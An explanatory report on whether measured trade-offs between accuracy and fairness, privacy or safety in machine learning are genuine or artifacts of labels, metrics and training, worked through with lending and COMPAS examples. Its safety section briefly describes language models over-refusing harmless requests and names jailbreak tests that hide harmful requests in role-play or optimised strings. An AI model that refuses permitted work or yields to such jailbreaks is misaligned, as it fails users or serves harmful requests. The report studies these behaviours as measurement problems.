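# Are measured trade-offs between fairness, privacy, safety and accuracy real or artifacts?

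## What a trade-off between two properties is and how it is measured

In machine learning, two properties of a system trade off when nobody can improve one without worsening the other. Researchers have reported trade-offs between accuracy and fairness to social groups, between accuracy and the privacy of the people in the training data, and, in language models, between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The idea comes from optimisation. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, illustrate it with a company that has a fixed amount of steel for building cars and planes. If the company already uses its steel well, it can build more planes only by building fewer cars, but if it wastes steel, it can build more of both. Much of the dispute over trade-offs in AI is about which of these two situations a given study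 has found. In this report, an artifact is the part of a measured trade-off that would disappear with better labels, metrics, comparisons or training.

### Accuracy and fairness

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example by predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Its accuracy is the share of cases in which its output matches the recorded label, usually measured on cases held back from training. Cooper and Abrams call this "label alignment" because it measures agreement with recorded labels, which can be wrong.

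Even the best classifier makes errors, because two applicants with identical files can behave differently. Let η(x, a) denote the probability that a person with features x from group a belongs to the positive class. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given data distribution, predicts "positive" whenever η is at least 1/2. Where η is 0.8, it approves every applicant and is wrong about one in five of them, an error rate that more training cannot reduce.

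Group fairness metrics compare a classifier's behaviour across groups such as races or sexes. With Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the label and A for the group, three metrics recur:

- Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The violation is |P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0)|.
- Equal opportunity requires that the classifier recognise truly positive members of each group at the same rate. The violation is |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0)|.
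- Equalized odds requires that both the false positive rate and the false negative rate be equal across groups.

The same predictions can satisfy some of these metrics and violate others. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in one group and 30 in the other would repay. A perfect classifier approves exactly those 90 people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. To close that gap, the lender has to reject people who would repay or approve people who would default. Fairness therefore conflicts with accuracy here under demographic parity but not under the other two metrics. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, find no universal definition of fairness in either the scientific literature or the international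 standards, which describe fairness in terms of respect for established facts, beliefs and norms. Whoever runs a study therefore has to choose the metric.

### Privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training process: one person's data barely changes what the process outputs. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A process M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

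Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small amount by which the bound set by ε may be exceeded. The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise.

The inequality is easier to read as a limit on an attacker who sees the output and guesses whether a certain person's data went in. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) states that e^ε times the attacker's false alarm rate, plus the rate of missed members, must be at least 1 − δ, and that the same must hold with the two rates swapped. If δ is zero and the false alarm rate is 5%, an attacker at ε = 1 must miss at least 86% of the people who were in the data. At ε = 8, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker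 who finds nearly all of them. Two studies of "private" training may therefore be measuring the accuracy lost to very different levels of privacy. NIST, the US standards institute, says that the lack of standards makes vendors' claims about differential privacy hard to use. It published a guide to judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

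Language-model studies often define privacy differently. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models in three ways. It prompts them to reproduce email addresses from the Enron corpus and personal details from legal texts, checks whether they decline to reveal information such as bank details, and compares their judgments of privacy scenarios with people's. None of these tests yields an ε, so a model may leak nothing on them and still have no privacy guarantee.

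### Safety

"Safety" covers at least three behaviours in this literature. The most common is refusing harmful requests, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes as the general working definition, though newer work also gives credit for a helpful explanation of why the model will not comply. Another is resistance to attack. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeed in direct tests, which state the harmful request openly, and in jailbreak tests, which hide it in role-play, coded language or an optimised string of text. The third is avoiding harmful actions, which applies to agents, models that act through software tools.

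Over-refusal and the safety tax are on the other side of the supposed trade-off. Over-refusal is when a language model declines a harmless request. The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the loss of general ability that follows safety training. These terms are used loosely too, and Deniz and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean over-refusal.

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and the concept behind it lead to poorly supported claims. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the same 18 models through several agent safety tests. One of them, AgentHarm, measures only how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, so a model that attempts the task and fails looks as safe as one that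 refuses. Another, R-Judge, tests whether a model can correctly label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, scoring 0.04.

Even a single test can measure several abilities at once. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, includes direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to the HarmBench results of 81 language models. A statistical model with three separate abilities, one per type of prompt, predicted held-out results better than one with a single tendency to refuse (a prediction loss of 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues,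 2026) points to a similar problem in BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A language model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. If a study finds a trade-off between BBQ accuracy and another property, that property may therefore conflict with reasoning rather than with fairness.

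### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a team trains five loan classifiers and measures each one's accuracy and demographic parity gap, where a smaller gap is fairer. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 points | none |
| B | 87% | 12 points | none |
| C | 82% | 4 points | none |
| D | 85% | 15 points | B |
| E | 81% | 10 points | C |

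Replacing D with B is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one property better and none worse. No such swap exists among A, B and C. A line through their measured pairs of scores is a trade-off curve, from which a study infers that the two properties conflict. C scores eight points lower than A on accuracy and sixteen points higher on fairness, which could suggest that a fairness gain of that size requires that loss of accuracy.

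Suppose another team uses the same data and a better training method to produce a model with 91% accuracy and a gap of 3 points, which dominates all five earlier models. The earlier measurements were correct, but the inference from them was wrong because A, B and C all lay short of the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable systems that nobody can improve on one property without worsening another. Two incomparable models show only that two systems differ. To establish a conflict between accuracy and fairness, one has to show that no achievable system matches both A's accuracy and C's fairness. That claim is about systems nobody has built, so it needs a proof or a bound, not just results from trained models.

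What is achievable also depends on which models are allowed. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies the frontier for a single linear model that must serve two groups, because lawyers commonly read US credit law as barring a separate model for each group. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the frontier over every possible classifier. Allowing more kinds of model can only move the frontier outwards, so a lender that must use a single model may face a steeper trade-off than one that can use several, even on the same data.

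### Four sources of a measured conflict

When a study finds that fairness, privacy or safety improved and accuracy fell, the drop in accuracy can have four sources, and each leaves different evidence.

The data distribution itself may limit how fair and accurate a classifier can be. Even the best possible classifier, given the recorded features, may treat groups unequally. Equal treatment then reduces accuracy, however good the training. This kind of conflict persists at the theoretical optimum, which researchers can compute exactly on synthetic data, where they know η, but must estimate or bound on real data. Wang, Gao and colleagues derived an upper bound on the frontier. Any trained model supplies a lower bound, so the true frontier lies between the two. In two standard datasets, the researchers also erased each feature with probability 10% for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other.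 As they erased more of the second group's data, the estimated frontier for all possible classifiers fell, and only better measurement of the people concerned could have raised it again.

Finite data adds a further loss, which shrinks as the samples grow. For their linear setting, Fallah and colleagues prove a bound on the distance to the frontier that falls with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times the data. Estimation can also raise one group's error while lowering the other's. The measured curve also depends on which test cases are sampled. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated the same model on two random test splits of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States, and got two visibly different trade-off curves. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve was worse than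 the other, which could be mistaken for a difference between methods. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Taufiq and colleagues use, gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way on accuracy measured with 1,000 test cases, at 95% confidence, which is larger than many published trade-offs.

The optimisation gap is the distance between the systems a training method found and the best systems possible on the same data. It becomes visible when a different method improves both properties on the same data. Sampling noise can produce the same pattern, so Taufiq and colleagues put confidence intervals around the estimated frontier and treat a method as deficient only if its curve falls outside them. The gap can be small. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that the best fairness methods of 2023 nearly reached their upper bound on COMPAS and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting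 income. They trained and tested on the full datasets to remove sampling error, so the result covers only optimisation, and only on two datasets that the field has used heavily.

Labels and metrics can distort scores without any change in the system. Researchers can test for this by holding a model's outputs fixed and rescoring them with better labels or another metric. Any change in the conflict then comes from the scoring. Cooper and Abrams describe Black loan applicants whom lenders wrongly marked as likely defaulters. A model that correctly predicts that these applicants will repay loses measured accuracy. A poor metric can distort scores as badly as wrong labels. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690.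 In the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Distortion can also hide a conflict, so removing it does not always make a trade-off smaller.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave part of this division an exact form. For one learning algorithm, the expected gap in error between two groups equals

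|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N is noise (error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes), B is bias (systematic misfit of the model) and V is variance (error from the accident of which training sample one drew). If noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without new information or added bias or variance. Chen and colleagues set mistaken labels aside, so the formula has no term for distortion. Measuring the terms is also hard. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the Bayes-optimal classifier is usually unavailable, and noise and bias are defined relative to it. Chen and colleagues instead retrained on growing samples and fitted curves of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, with n the sample size and δ here a constant floor. The part that falls with n is the cost of finite data. The floor mixes noise with bias, and separating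 those takes a different kind of model.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some studies compare one system before and after an intervention. This gives the best evidence about cause, since little else changes, but it does not show that a loss was unavoidable. Deniz and colleagues compared base models with versions that other developers had distilled, that is, trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut one base model's score for robustness to adversarial inputs from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. That drop alone does not show that distilling reasoning necessarily reduces robustness, because a different distillation method raised the robustness of the base model Qwen2.5-14B, while R1 distillation sharply reduced it.

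Other studies run one training process in many configurations. They usually use scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number that ordinary training can optimise. Taufiq and colleagues minimise prediction loss + λ × unfairness. Only accuracy counts at λ = 0, and raising λ gives fairness more weight. Varying λ traces a curve that shows how the accuracy lost for a given gain in fairness changes, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot show. The curve applies only to that method, model class and dataset. If the method is poor, every point on the curve falls short of the frontier, even if the curve is smooth and looks convincing.

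The third approach compares many finished models. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 language models. Such a comparison is a good way to refute claims that two properties can't be combined, because one model that has both is enough. GPT-4o scored 97.5 for safety alignment and 94.4 for answering harmless prompts, so high scores on both tests are achievable, although Claude-3.5 scored 99.3 and only 67.2. On resistance to jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored only 51.4 against 70.5 for Claude-3.5, so the answer depends again on which kind of safety is meant. The comparison can't show what would happen to a given model if its developer made it safer, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. If no model scores high on two properties, the reason may be that no developer has tried to build one that does. Results from small collections are also unstable. In Wang and colleagues' agent-safety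 audit, an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models disappeared when they had 18.

### A mathematical fact or a modelling choice

Many researchers regard the conflict between fairness and accuracy as a fact to manage. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) calls it inherent. By definition, no classifier is more accurate than the Bayes-optimal one. If that classifier violates the fairness requirement, meeting the requirement means choosing a different classifier, so accuracy can only stay level or fall. On this view, the useful task is to estimate the best possible trade-off curve and measure every method against it. Fallah and colleagues compare the problem to the economist's choice between equity and efficiency. A planner decides how much weight to give each group's errors, and the frontier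 shows the available options. Language research took up the theme later. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology and finds that the workshop turned towards conflicts between such properties in 2024.

Cooper and Abrams object that the field accepted the conflict between fairness and accuracy too readily. They say most papers observe a trade-off in experiments and then adopt it as the way to model the problem, without characterising it in theory. They add that researchers write of the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever of a cost of accuracy, which puts the burden of justification on those who favour fairness. Their most serious objection is that if past discrimination shaped the labels, accuracy measured against them partly rewards reproducing that discrimination, and the supposed trade-off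 is between fairness and unfairness. They also deny that equality of rates is the same as fairness. Affirmative action treats applicants unequally in the mathematical sense to correct for unequal starting points, and no parity metric can account for that.

The two sides disagree more about the theorem's inputs than about its mathematics. The theorem holds for any choice of labels and metric, so it cannot show that the labels are right. It also doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether a trained system is near the limit. But wrong labels don't explain every trade-off, since demographic parity reduced accuracy in the lending example above even though every label was true. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, takes a middle position. It argues that a trade-off is inevitable in theory if the most accurate model errs differently across groups and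 nobody can improve it for the worst-off group, but that researchers have repeatedly improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

Cooper and Abrams are also wary of that remedy. Chen and colleagues had argued that society can often increase fairness by collecting more data instead of giving up accuracy. Cooper and Abrams reply that collecting more data on marginalised people means more surveillance of groups that are already disproportionately surveilled. They argue that researchers who propose it should state surveillance as an explicit constraint and ask how much of it a gain in fairness is worth.

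## The least accuracy that a fairness requirement can cost

For any data distribution and fairness metric, meeting the metric involves a minimum loss of accuracy that no training method can avoid. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the classifier with the smallest loss is known to be the Bayes-optimal classifier with its threshold raised for one group and lowered for the other.

### A separate threshold for each group

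If an applicant has repayment probability η, approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. Approval therefore adds 1 − 2η expected errors compared with rejection. This is negative when η exceeds 1/2, so the unconstrained rule approves everyone above 1/2.

Now let the lender also pay a price λ for the gap in approval rates between group 1, which has the higher rate, and group 0. If π_a is group a's share of all applicants, one more approval in group 1 widens the gap in proportion to 1/π₁, and one more in group 0 narrows it in proportion to 1/π₀. The expression (2a − 1)/π_a covers both cases, because 2a − 1 equals 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. Approval is worthwhile when the errors it adds and the price it incurs sum to zero or less:

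1 − 2η(x, a) + λ(2a − 1)/π_a ≤ 0.

Solving for η gives the rule that Sharma and colleagues use for demographic parity. The lender approves when

η(x, a) ≥ 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a).

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, so approving an applicant changes the gap in proportion to η, the probability that the applicant would repay. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues proved that the best classifier again has one threshold per group. In the notation of Sharma and colleagues, the threshold for group a is 1/(2 − (2a − 1)λ/π₁ₐ), where π₁ₐ is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay.

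Suppose the two groups are equally large, and repayment probabilities are uniformly distributed from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. The demographic parity thresholds are then 1/2 + λ for group 1 and 1/2 − λ for group 0.

| Threshold, group 1 / group 0 | Approved, group 1 / group 0 | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 62.5% / 37.5% | 25 points | 28.75% |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 56.25% / 43.75% | 12.5 points | 29.06% |
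| 0.60 / 0.40 | 50% / 50% | 0 points | 30.00% |

Closing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, but closing half of it lowers accuracy by only 0.31. The lender starts by rejecting group 1 applicants whose chance of repaying is just above 50% and approving group 0 applicants just below it. These applicants are about as likely to repay as not, so reversing the decisions on them adds few errors. Rejecting an applicant with η = 0.51 adds 0.02 expected errors, while rejecting one with η = 0.6 adds 0.2. As the thresholds move apart, the lender has to reverse decisions it was more sure about. In this example, closing the first five points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.05 points, and closing the last five lowers it by 0.45. λ is also the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap narrows. At λ = 0.1, where the gap closes, that rate is 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of the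 gap.

Studies that require exact parity therefore measure the end of the curve where accuracy falls most. US employment guidelines use a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discriminatory effect. In the example, the lender meets that standard by approving 55.6% of group 1 and 44.4% of group 0, which lowers accuracy by 0.39 points.

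### What makes the minimum larger or smaller

Better information about applicants reduces errors, but it can increase the accuracy lost by requiring demographic parity. In the example, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay. If the lender could foresee every outcome, each applicant's probability of repaying would be 0 or 1, so no decisions would be borderline. The unconstrained classifier would make no errors, and its approval rates for the two groups would differ by 20 points. To approve 50 of every 100 applicants in each group, the lender would have to reject 10 in group 1 who would have repaid and approve 10 in group 0 who would default.

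The trend reverses for equal opportunity, because a perfect classifier satisfies it without losing accuracy. In the original example, where repayment is uncertain, the unconstrained classifier approves 78.1% of those who would repay in group 1 and 60.9% in group 0. Thresholds of about 0.562 for group 1 and 0.429 for group 0 bring both rates to 71.3%.

| | Uncertain repayment | Perfect foresight |
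|---|---|---|
| Error without a fairness requirement | 28.75% | 0% |
| Added by demographic parity | 1.25 points | 10 points |
| Added by equal opportunity | 0.56 points | 0 points |

More informative features can remove the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity, but not the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity if the groups' true rates of the predicted outcome differ.

Perfect foresight also creates a technical difficulty, because the lender has to reject one in six of the group 1 applicants who would repay, but all of them have η = 1, so no threshold can separate them. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that in a broad setting the best fair classifier still has one threshold per group, but may have to choose at random among people who fall exactly on it. Alabdulmohsin takes this as support for postprocessing, which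 means training a model first and then adjusting its decisions for fairness. Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no large group of people shares exactly the same probability.

A fairness requirement can reduce accuracy much more when the lender may not use an applicant's group when deciding. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the best threshold then varies from person to person, depending on how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group. For two equal groups and demographic parity, the derivation above gives a threshold of 1/2 + λ(2q(x) − 1), where q(x) is the probability that a person with features x is in group 1. If the features reveal nothing about the group, q(x) is 1/2 and the threshold stays at 1/2.

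Suppose the lender in the example sees only each applicant's repayment probability. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the two groups are equally common, so decisions there affect both approval rates equally. The lender can change the gap only through applicants above 0.8, who all belong to group 1, and those below 0.2, who all belong to group 0. The most accurate way to reach parity is to reject everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 and approve everyone between 0.1 and 0.2. This lowers accuracy by 8.75 points, compared with 1.25 when the lender can use group membership. Even halving the gap lowers accuracy by 4.06 points, because the lender has to reverse decisions it was confident about. The policy is also hard to defend, since it rejects an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying and approves one with a 55% chance. Groups in real data seldom separate this cleanly, but the example shows that the same data can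 produce a mild or a severe trade-off, depending on whether the law lets the classifier use group membership.

Menon and Williamson show that the size of the trade-off depends on how closely the probability of a positive label aligns with the probability of belonging to a group, given the same features. They reach this result by treating a fairness measure as a prediction task in reverse, in which an observer tries to infer a person's group from the decision. Decisions satisfy demographic parity when no observer can do this better than by chance. In the example, an observer who guesses "group 1" for everyone approved and "group 0" for everyone rejected is wrong 37.5% of the time under the unconstrained rule and 50% of the time at parity. If the features that predict repayment also predict the group, a lender that hides the group from such an observer has to discard information about repayment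 too.

With one threshold per group, the minimum accuracy lost to demographic parity or equal opportunity rises smoothly, and ever more steeply, as the requirement tightens. In other settings, accuracy can drop abruptly. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens under certain conditions when equalized odds is tightened past a certain level and other features only partly reveal a person's group. It also reproduces the drop on synthetic data. The drop disappears if the classifier may make random choices. A lender that picks one of two classifiers at random for each applicant gets the average of their accuracies, with a fairness violation no larger than the average of theirs. It can therefore do at least as well as any point on the straight line between the two, but identical applicants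 may get different answers.

### Fairness metrics that exclude one another

Closing one gap between groups can widen another. In the lending example, with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, 75% of approved applicants in group 1 repay, against 65% in group 0. When the lender equalises approval rates by moving the thresholds to 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, the repayment rates become 80% and 60%. The gap in repayment between approved applicants in the two groups doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

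A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, involved a conflict of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both claims could be true, and that the imbalance ProPublica found followed from the property Northpointe defended.

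Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The correctly flagged people make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and the wrongly flagged make up (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrongly to correctly flagged people is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

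FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different p, their false positive rates have to differ. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a score has a PPV of 65% and misses 35% of reoffenders in both groups. These two values are invented. The last two factors then multiply to 0.35, and the false positive rates are

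- 0.51/0.49 × 0.35 = 36.4% for black defendants
- 0.39/0.61 × 0.35 = 22.4% for white defendants.

Setting both groups' false positive rates to 30% instead, while keeping the PPV at 65%, would require failing to flag 46% of black reoffenders but only 13% of white ones. The remaining option is to equalise both the false positive and false negative rates across groups and accept that a high-risk rating is less reliable for one group.

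The identity uses only four counts of people, not an accuracy score, a model or a training method, so it holds for human judges as much as for neural networks. Biased arrest records could distort the 51% and the 39%, which would change the size of the imbalance but not the identity. The conflict vanishes if the groups reoffend at the same rate. It also vanishes for a perfect predictor, because with a PPV of 100% the false positive rate is zero in every group. As a predictor gets closer to perfect, the unavoidable differences between groups shrink.

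Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at every high-risk cutoff of 4 or more on its ten-point scale but did not balance the error rates at any cutoff. The imbalance was still significant at 7, the cutoff proposed by some critics who thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low. Chouldechova also showed that if a high-risk rating moves a defendant from the shortest to the longest permitted penalty, the average difference in sentence between groups is the gap between those two penalties times the difference in the groups' rates of high-risk ratings. With the invented rates above and a gap of two years, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 3.4 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

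Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy at most one constraint on error rates, such as equal false negative rates. When a study finds that a model improves on one of these metrics and gets worse on another, the cause may therefore be a limit that applies to every imperfect model.

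### Estimating the frontier from data

The simplest way to estimate the minimum loss of accuracy on real data is to insert estimated probabilities into the optimal rule. One model estimates the probability of a positive label and, if the group is unavailable at decision time, another estimates the probability of group membership. Menon and Williamson proposed this "plug-in" method, and Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues proved in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) that it converges to the best possible classifier as the data grow. How much data it needs depends on how hard the two probabilities are to learn and on how many people lie close to the decision boundary, where a small error in η reverses the decision.

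Sharma and colleagues need only a list of soft labels, which are estimates of η for individual cases, and each person's group. They don't need features or a new model. They split the list in two, using the first part to calculate the group shares that set the thresholds and the second to calculate the error and the fairness gap at those thresholds. Raising λ never widens the gap in the original direction and never lowers the error, so they can find the point of zero gap by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of λ. For demographic parity, they only have to search between 0 and the larger group's share of the population.

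They tested the method on three sources of soft labels:

- synthetic data with 100 features drawn from bell-shaped distributions, where they could compute η exactly
- CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that 50 people each labelled, where the soft label is the share of annotators who chose a category
- the Adult income data, with probabilities from a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, in place of true soft labels.

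No standard fairness dataset has soft labels, so the researchers used CIFAR-10H, which contains no social groups. They treated one division of the pictures, such as animals against artefacts, as the label and another as the "group". Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve had lower error at a given gap than three established fairness methods on all three sources, and it varied least between runs. Many of the competing methods had more error than the Bayes-optimal classifier even where the fairness requirement was inactive. Fairness can't explain that excess error, which the researchers suspect comes from overfitting.

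A competing method, MIFPO, produced an even lower curve for demographic parity in almost all cases. Nothing can lie below the true frontier, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong in those cases. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to MIFPO because it solves a substitute problem and isn't guaranteed to reach the true frontier. Their explanation is most convincing on the synthetic data, where the soft labels are exact.

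Noisy soft labels are the method's main weakness, because the proofs assume exact ones. If people are evenly split on how to label a picture, η is 0.5 and even the best classifier is wrong half the time. But a sample of 50 annotators will rarely split exactly 25 to 25, and any imbalance lowers the estimated error, which averages about 44% for such a picture. Random noise therefore tends to make the best possible classifier look more accurate than it is, and researchers who rely on the estimate will attribute too much of a measured loss to the training method. Logistic regression adds a different risk, because its probabilities may be systematically too confident. On Adult, the estimated curve lay below those of the established methods, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because an over-optimistic one would also lie below them.

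The estimate of the demographic parity threshold is also less certain when a group is small. The number of soft labels that guarantees a given precision can grow with 1/π_a⁴, where π_a is the group's share of the population. That term is 625 times as large for a group that makes up 10% of the population as for one that makes up half. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data may need far fewer labels.

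Taufiq and colleagues estimate what models of a given type can achieve, which is often the more practical question. Tracing a curve usually requires training a separate model for each value of λ. They instead train one neural network that takes λ as an additional input and is trained on many values of it, so a user can later trace the whole curve by varying λ. In their experiments, one such network took about 105 minutes to train, whereas each competing method that applied fairness during training needed about 40 models at 85 to 100 minutes each.

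The upper limit of the confidence interval around the curve is more reliable than the lower limit. The upper limit holds however poor the network is, because the best possible model can at least match the network's accuracy and fairness violation, so the limit only has to allow for sampling error. The lower limit also depends on how far the network falls short of the best model, which is unknown. To check it, Taufiq and colleagues trained two additional models in the ordinary way and lowered the limit whenever one of them beat the network, which happened for two of 12 curves. This check would miss a shortcoming that all three models shared.

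The 12 curves covered three fairness metrics on each of four datasets, Adult, COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Jigsaw (online comments). Near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. On CelebA, the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. Taufiq and colleagues then compared the results of existing fairness methods with the 95% intervals. Adversarial training, in which a second network tries to infer the group from the predictions, did worse than the interval allowed in 45% of cases. The reductions method, which turns the fairness requirement into a series of reweighted training problems, did so in 21% of cases, and a method based on kernel density estimation did so in 3%. Almost no results were better than the intervals allowed. The trade-off measured on the same dataset can therefore be steep or mild depending on the method, and for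 the weaker methods much of the measured loss is an optimisation gap.

Fallah and colleagues study how a limited sample affects a planner who knows which point on the frontier to aim for. For their linear models, they define unfairness as the difference between two groups' average squared errors, so their numbers can't be compared with gaps in approval rates. Here λ is the weight on one group's error and 1 − λ is the weight on the other's, so λ expresses a social preference rather than the rate at which accuracy is traded for fairness.

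Their main finding concerns how estimation error affects each group. Suppose a single feature has the same spread in both groups, its ideal coefficient is 1 for the red group and 0 for the blue group, and the planner weights the groups equally. The best shared coefficient is 0.5. If the planner estimates 0.55 from a sample instead, the red group's squared error falls by 0.0475 and the blue group's rises by 0.0525. The average rises by only 0.0025, so a small overall loss can hide a shift between the groups about twenty times as large. With enough data, and when the spread of the features is known and equal in every direction, each group has close to an even chance of gaining from the estimation error. Researchers who retrain a model on one small sample could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of their fairness method.

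The October 2026 revision of the paper also derives how to divide a fixed number of observations between groups. If the planner already knows how the features vary in each group, more observations should go to the group with the larger weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. In one simulation, the formula gave 73% as the best share for the red group, and error was lowest at about 71%. If the planner has to learn the features' variation from the same sample, there is a second source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' ideal models and shifts the best split towards samples of equal size. The simulations also showed that models trained for an extreme weight behaved like models trained for a more moderate one, so the trade-off a planner gets can differ from the one requested. All the experiments used synthetic data, and the exact results require outcomes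 to follow a linear model within each group. For logistic regression and similar models, Fallah and colleagues derived an approximation with the same two sources of error.

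## Biased labels in the test data

The minimum losses calculated above hold only if the recorded labels are correct. If the labels are wrong for one group, a test can show a conflict between fairness and accuracy that doesn't exist.

Suppose an employer has records on 50 applicants in group A and 50 in group B. In each group 25 people are truly qualified, but the records list 10 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. One classifier copies the records, and another identifies every qualified applicant correctly. A third approves 25 people in each group, but in group B these are the 15 people listed as qualified and 10 who really are unqualified.

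| Classifier | Approved, A / B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50% / 30% | 100% | 90% |
| Correct | 50% / 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Equal rates, wrong people | 50% / 50% | 90% | 80% |

Replacing the copying classifier with the correct one closes a 20-point gap in approval rates. Accuracy falls by 10 points when measured against the records, but actually rises by 10 points. The third classifier makes 20 mistakes and still gets the same scores on the records as the correct one, so a result that looks fair doesn't show that a classifier has corrected the right labels.

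Wrong labels also distort any fairness metric that uses them. The records list 35 people in group B as unqualified, and the correct classifier approves 10 of them. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 29% in group B and zero in group A, which violates equalized odds. The copying classifier appears to satisfy equalized odds, although it rejects 40% of the qualified people in group B and none in group A. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so mislabelling leaves it unchanged.

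### Wrong labels and skewed samples

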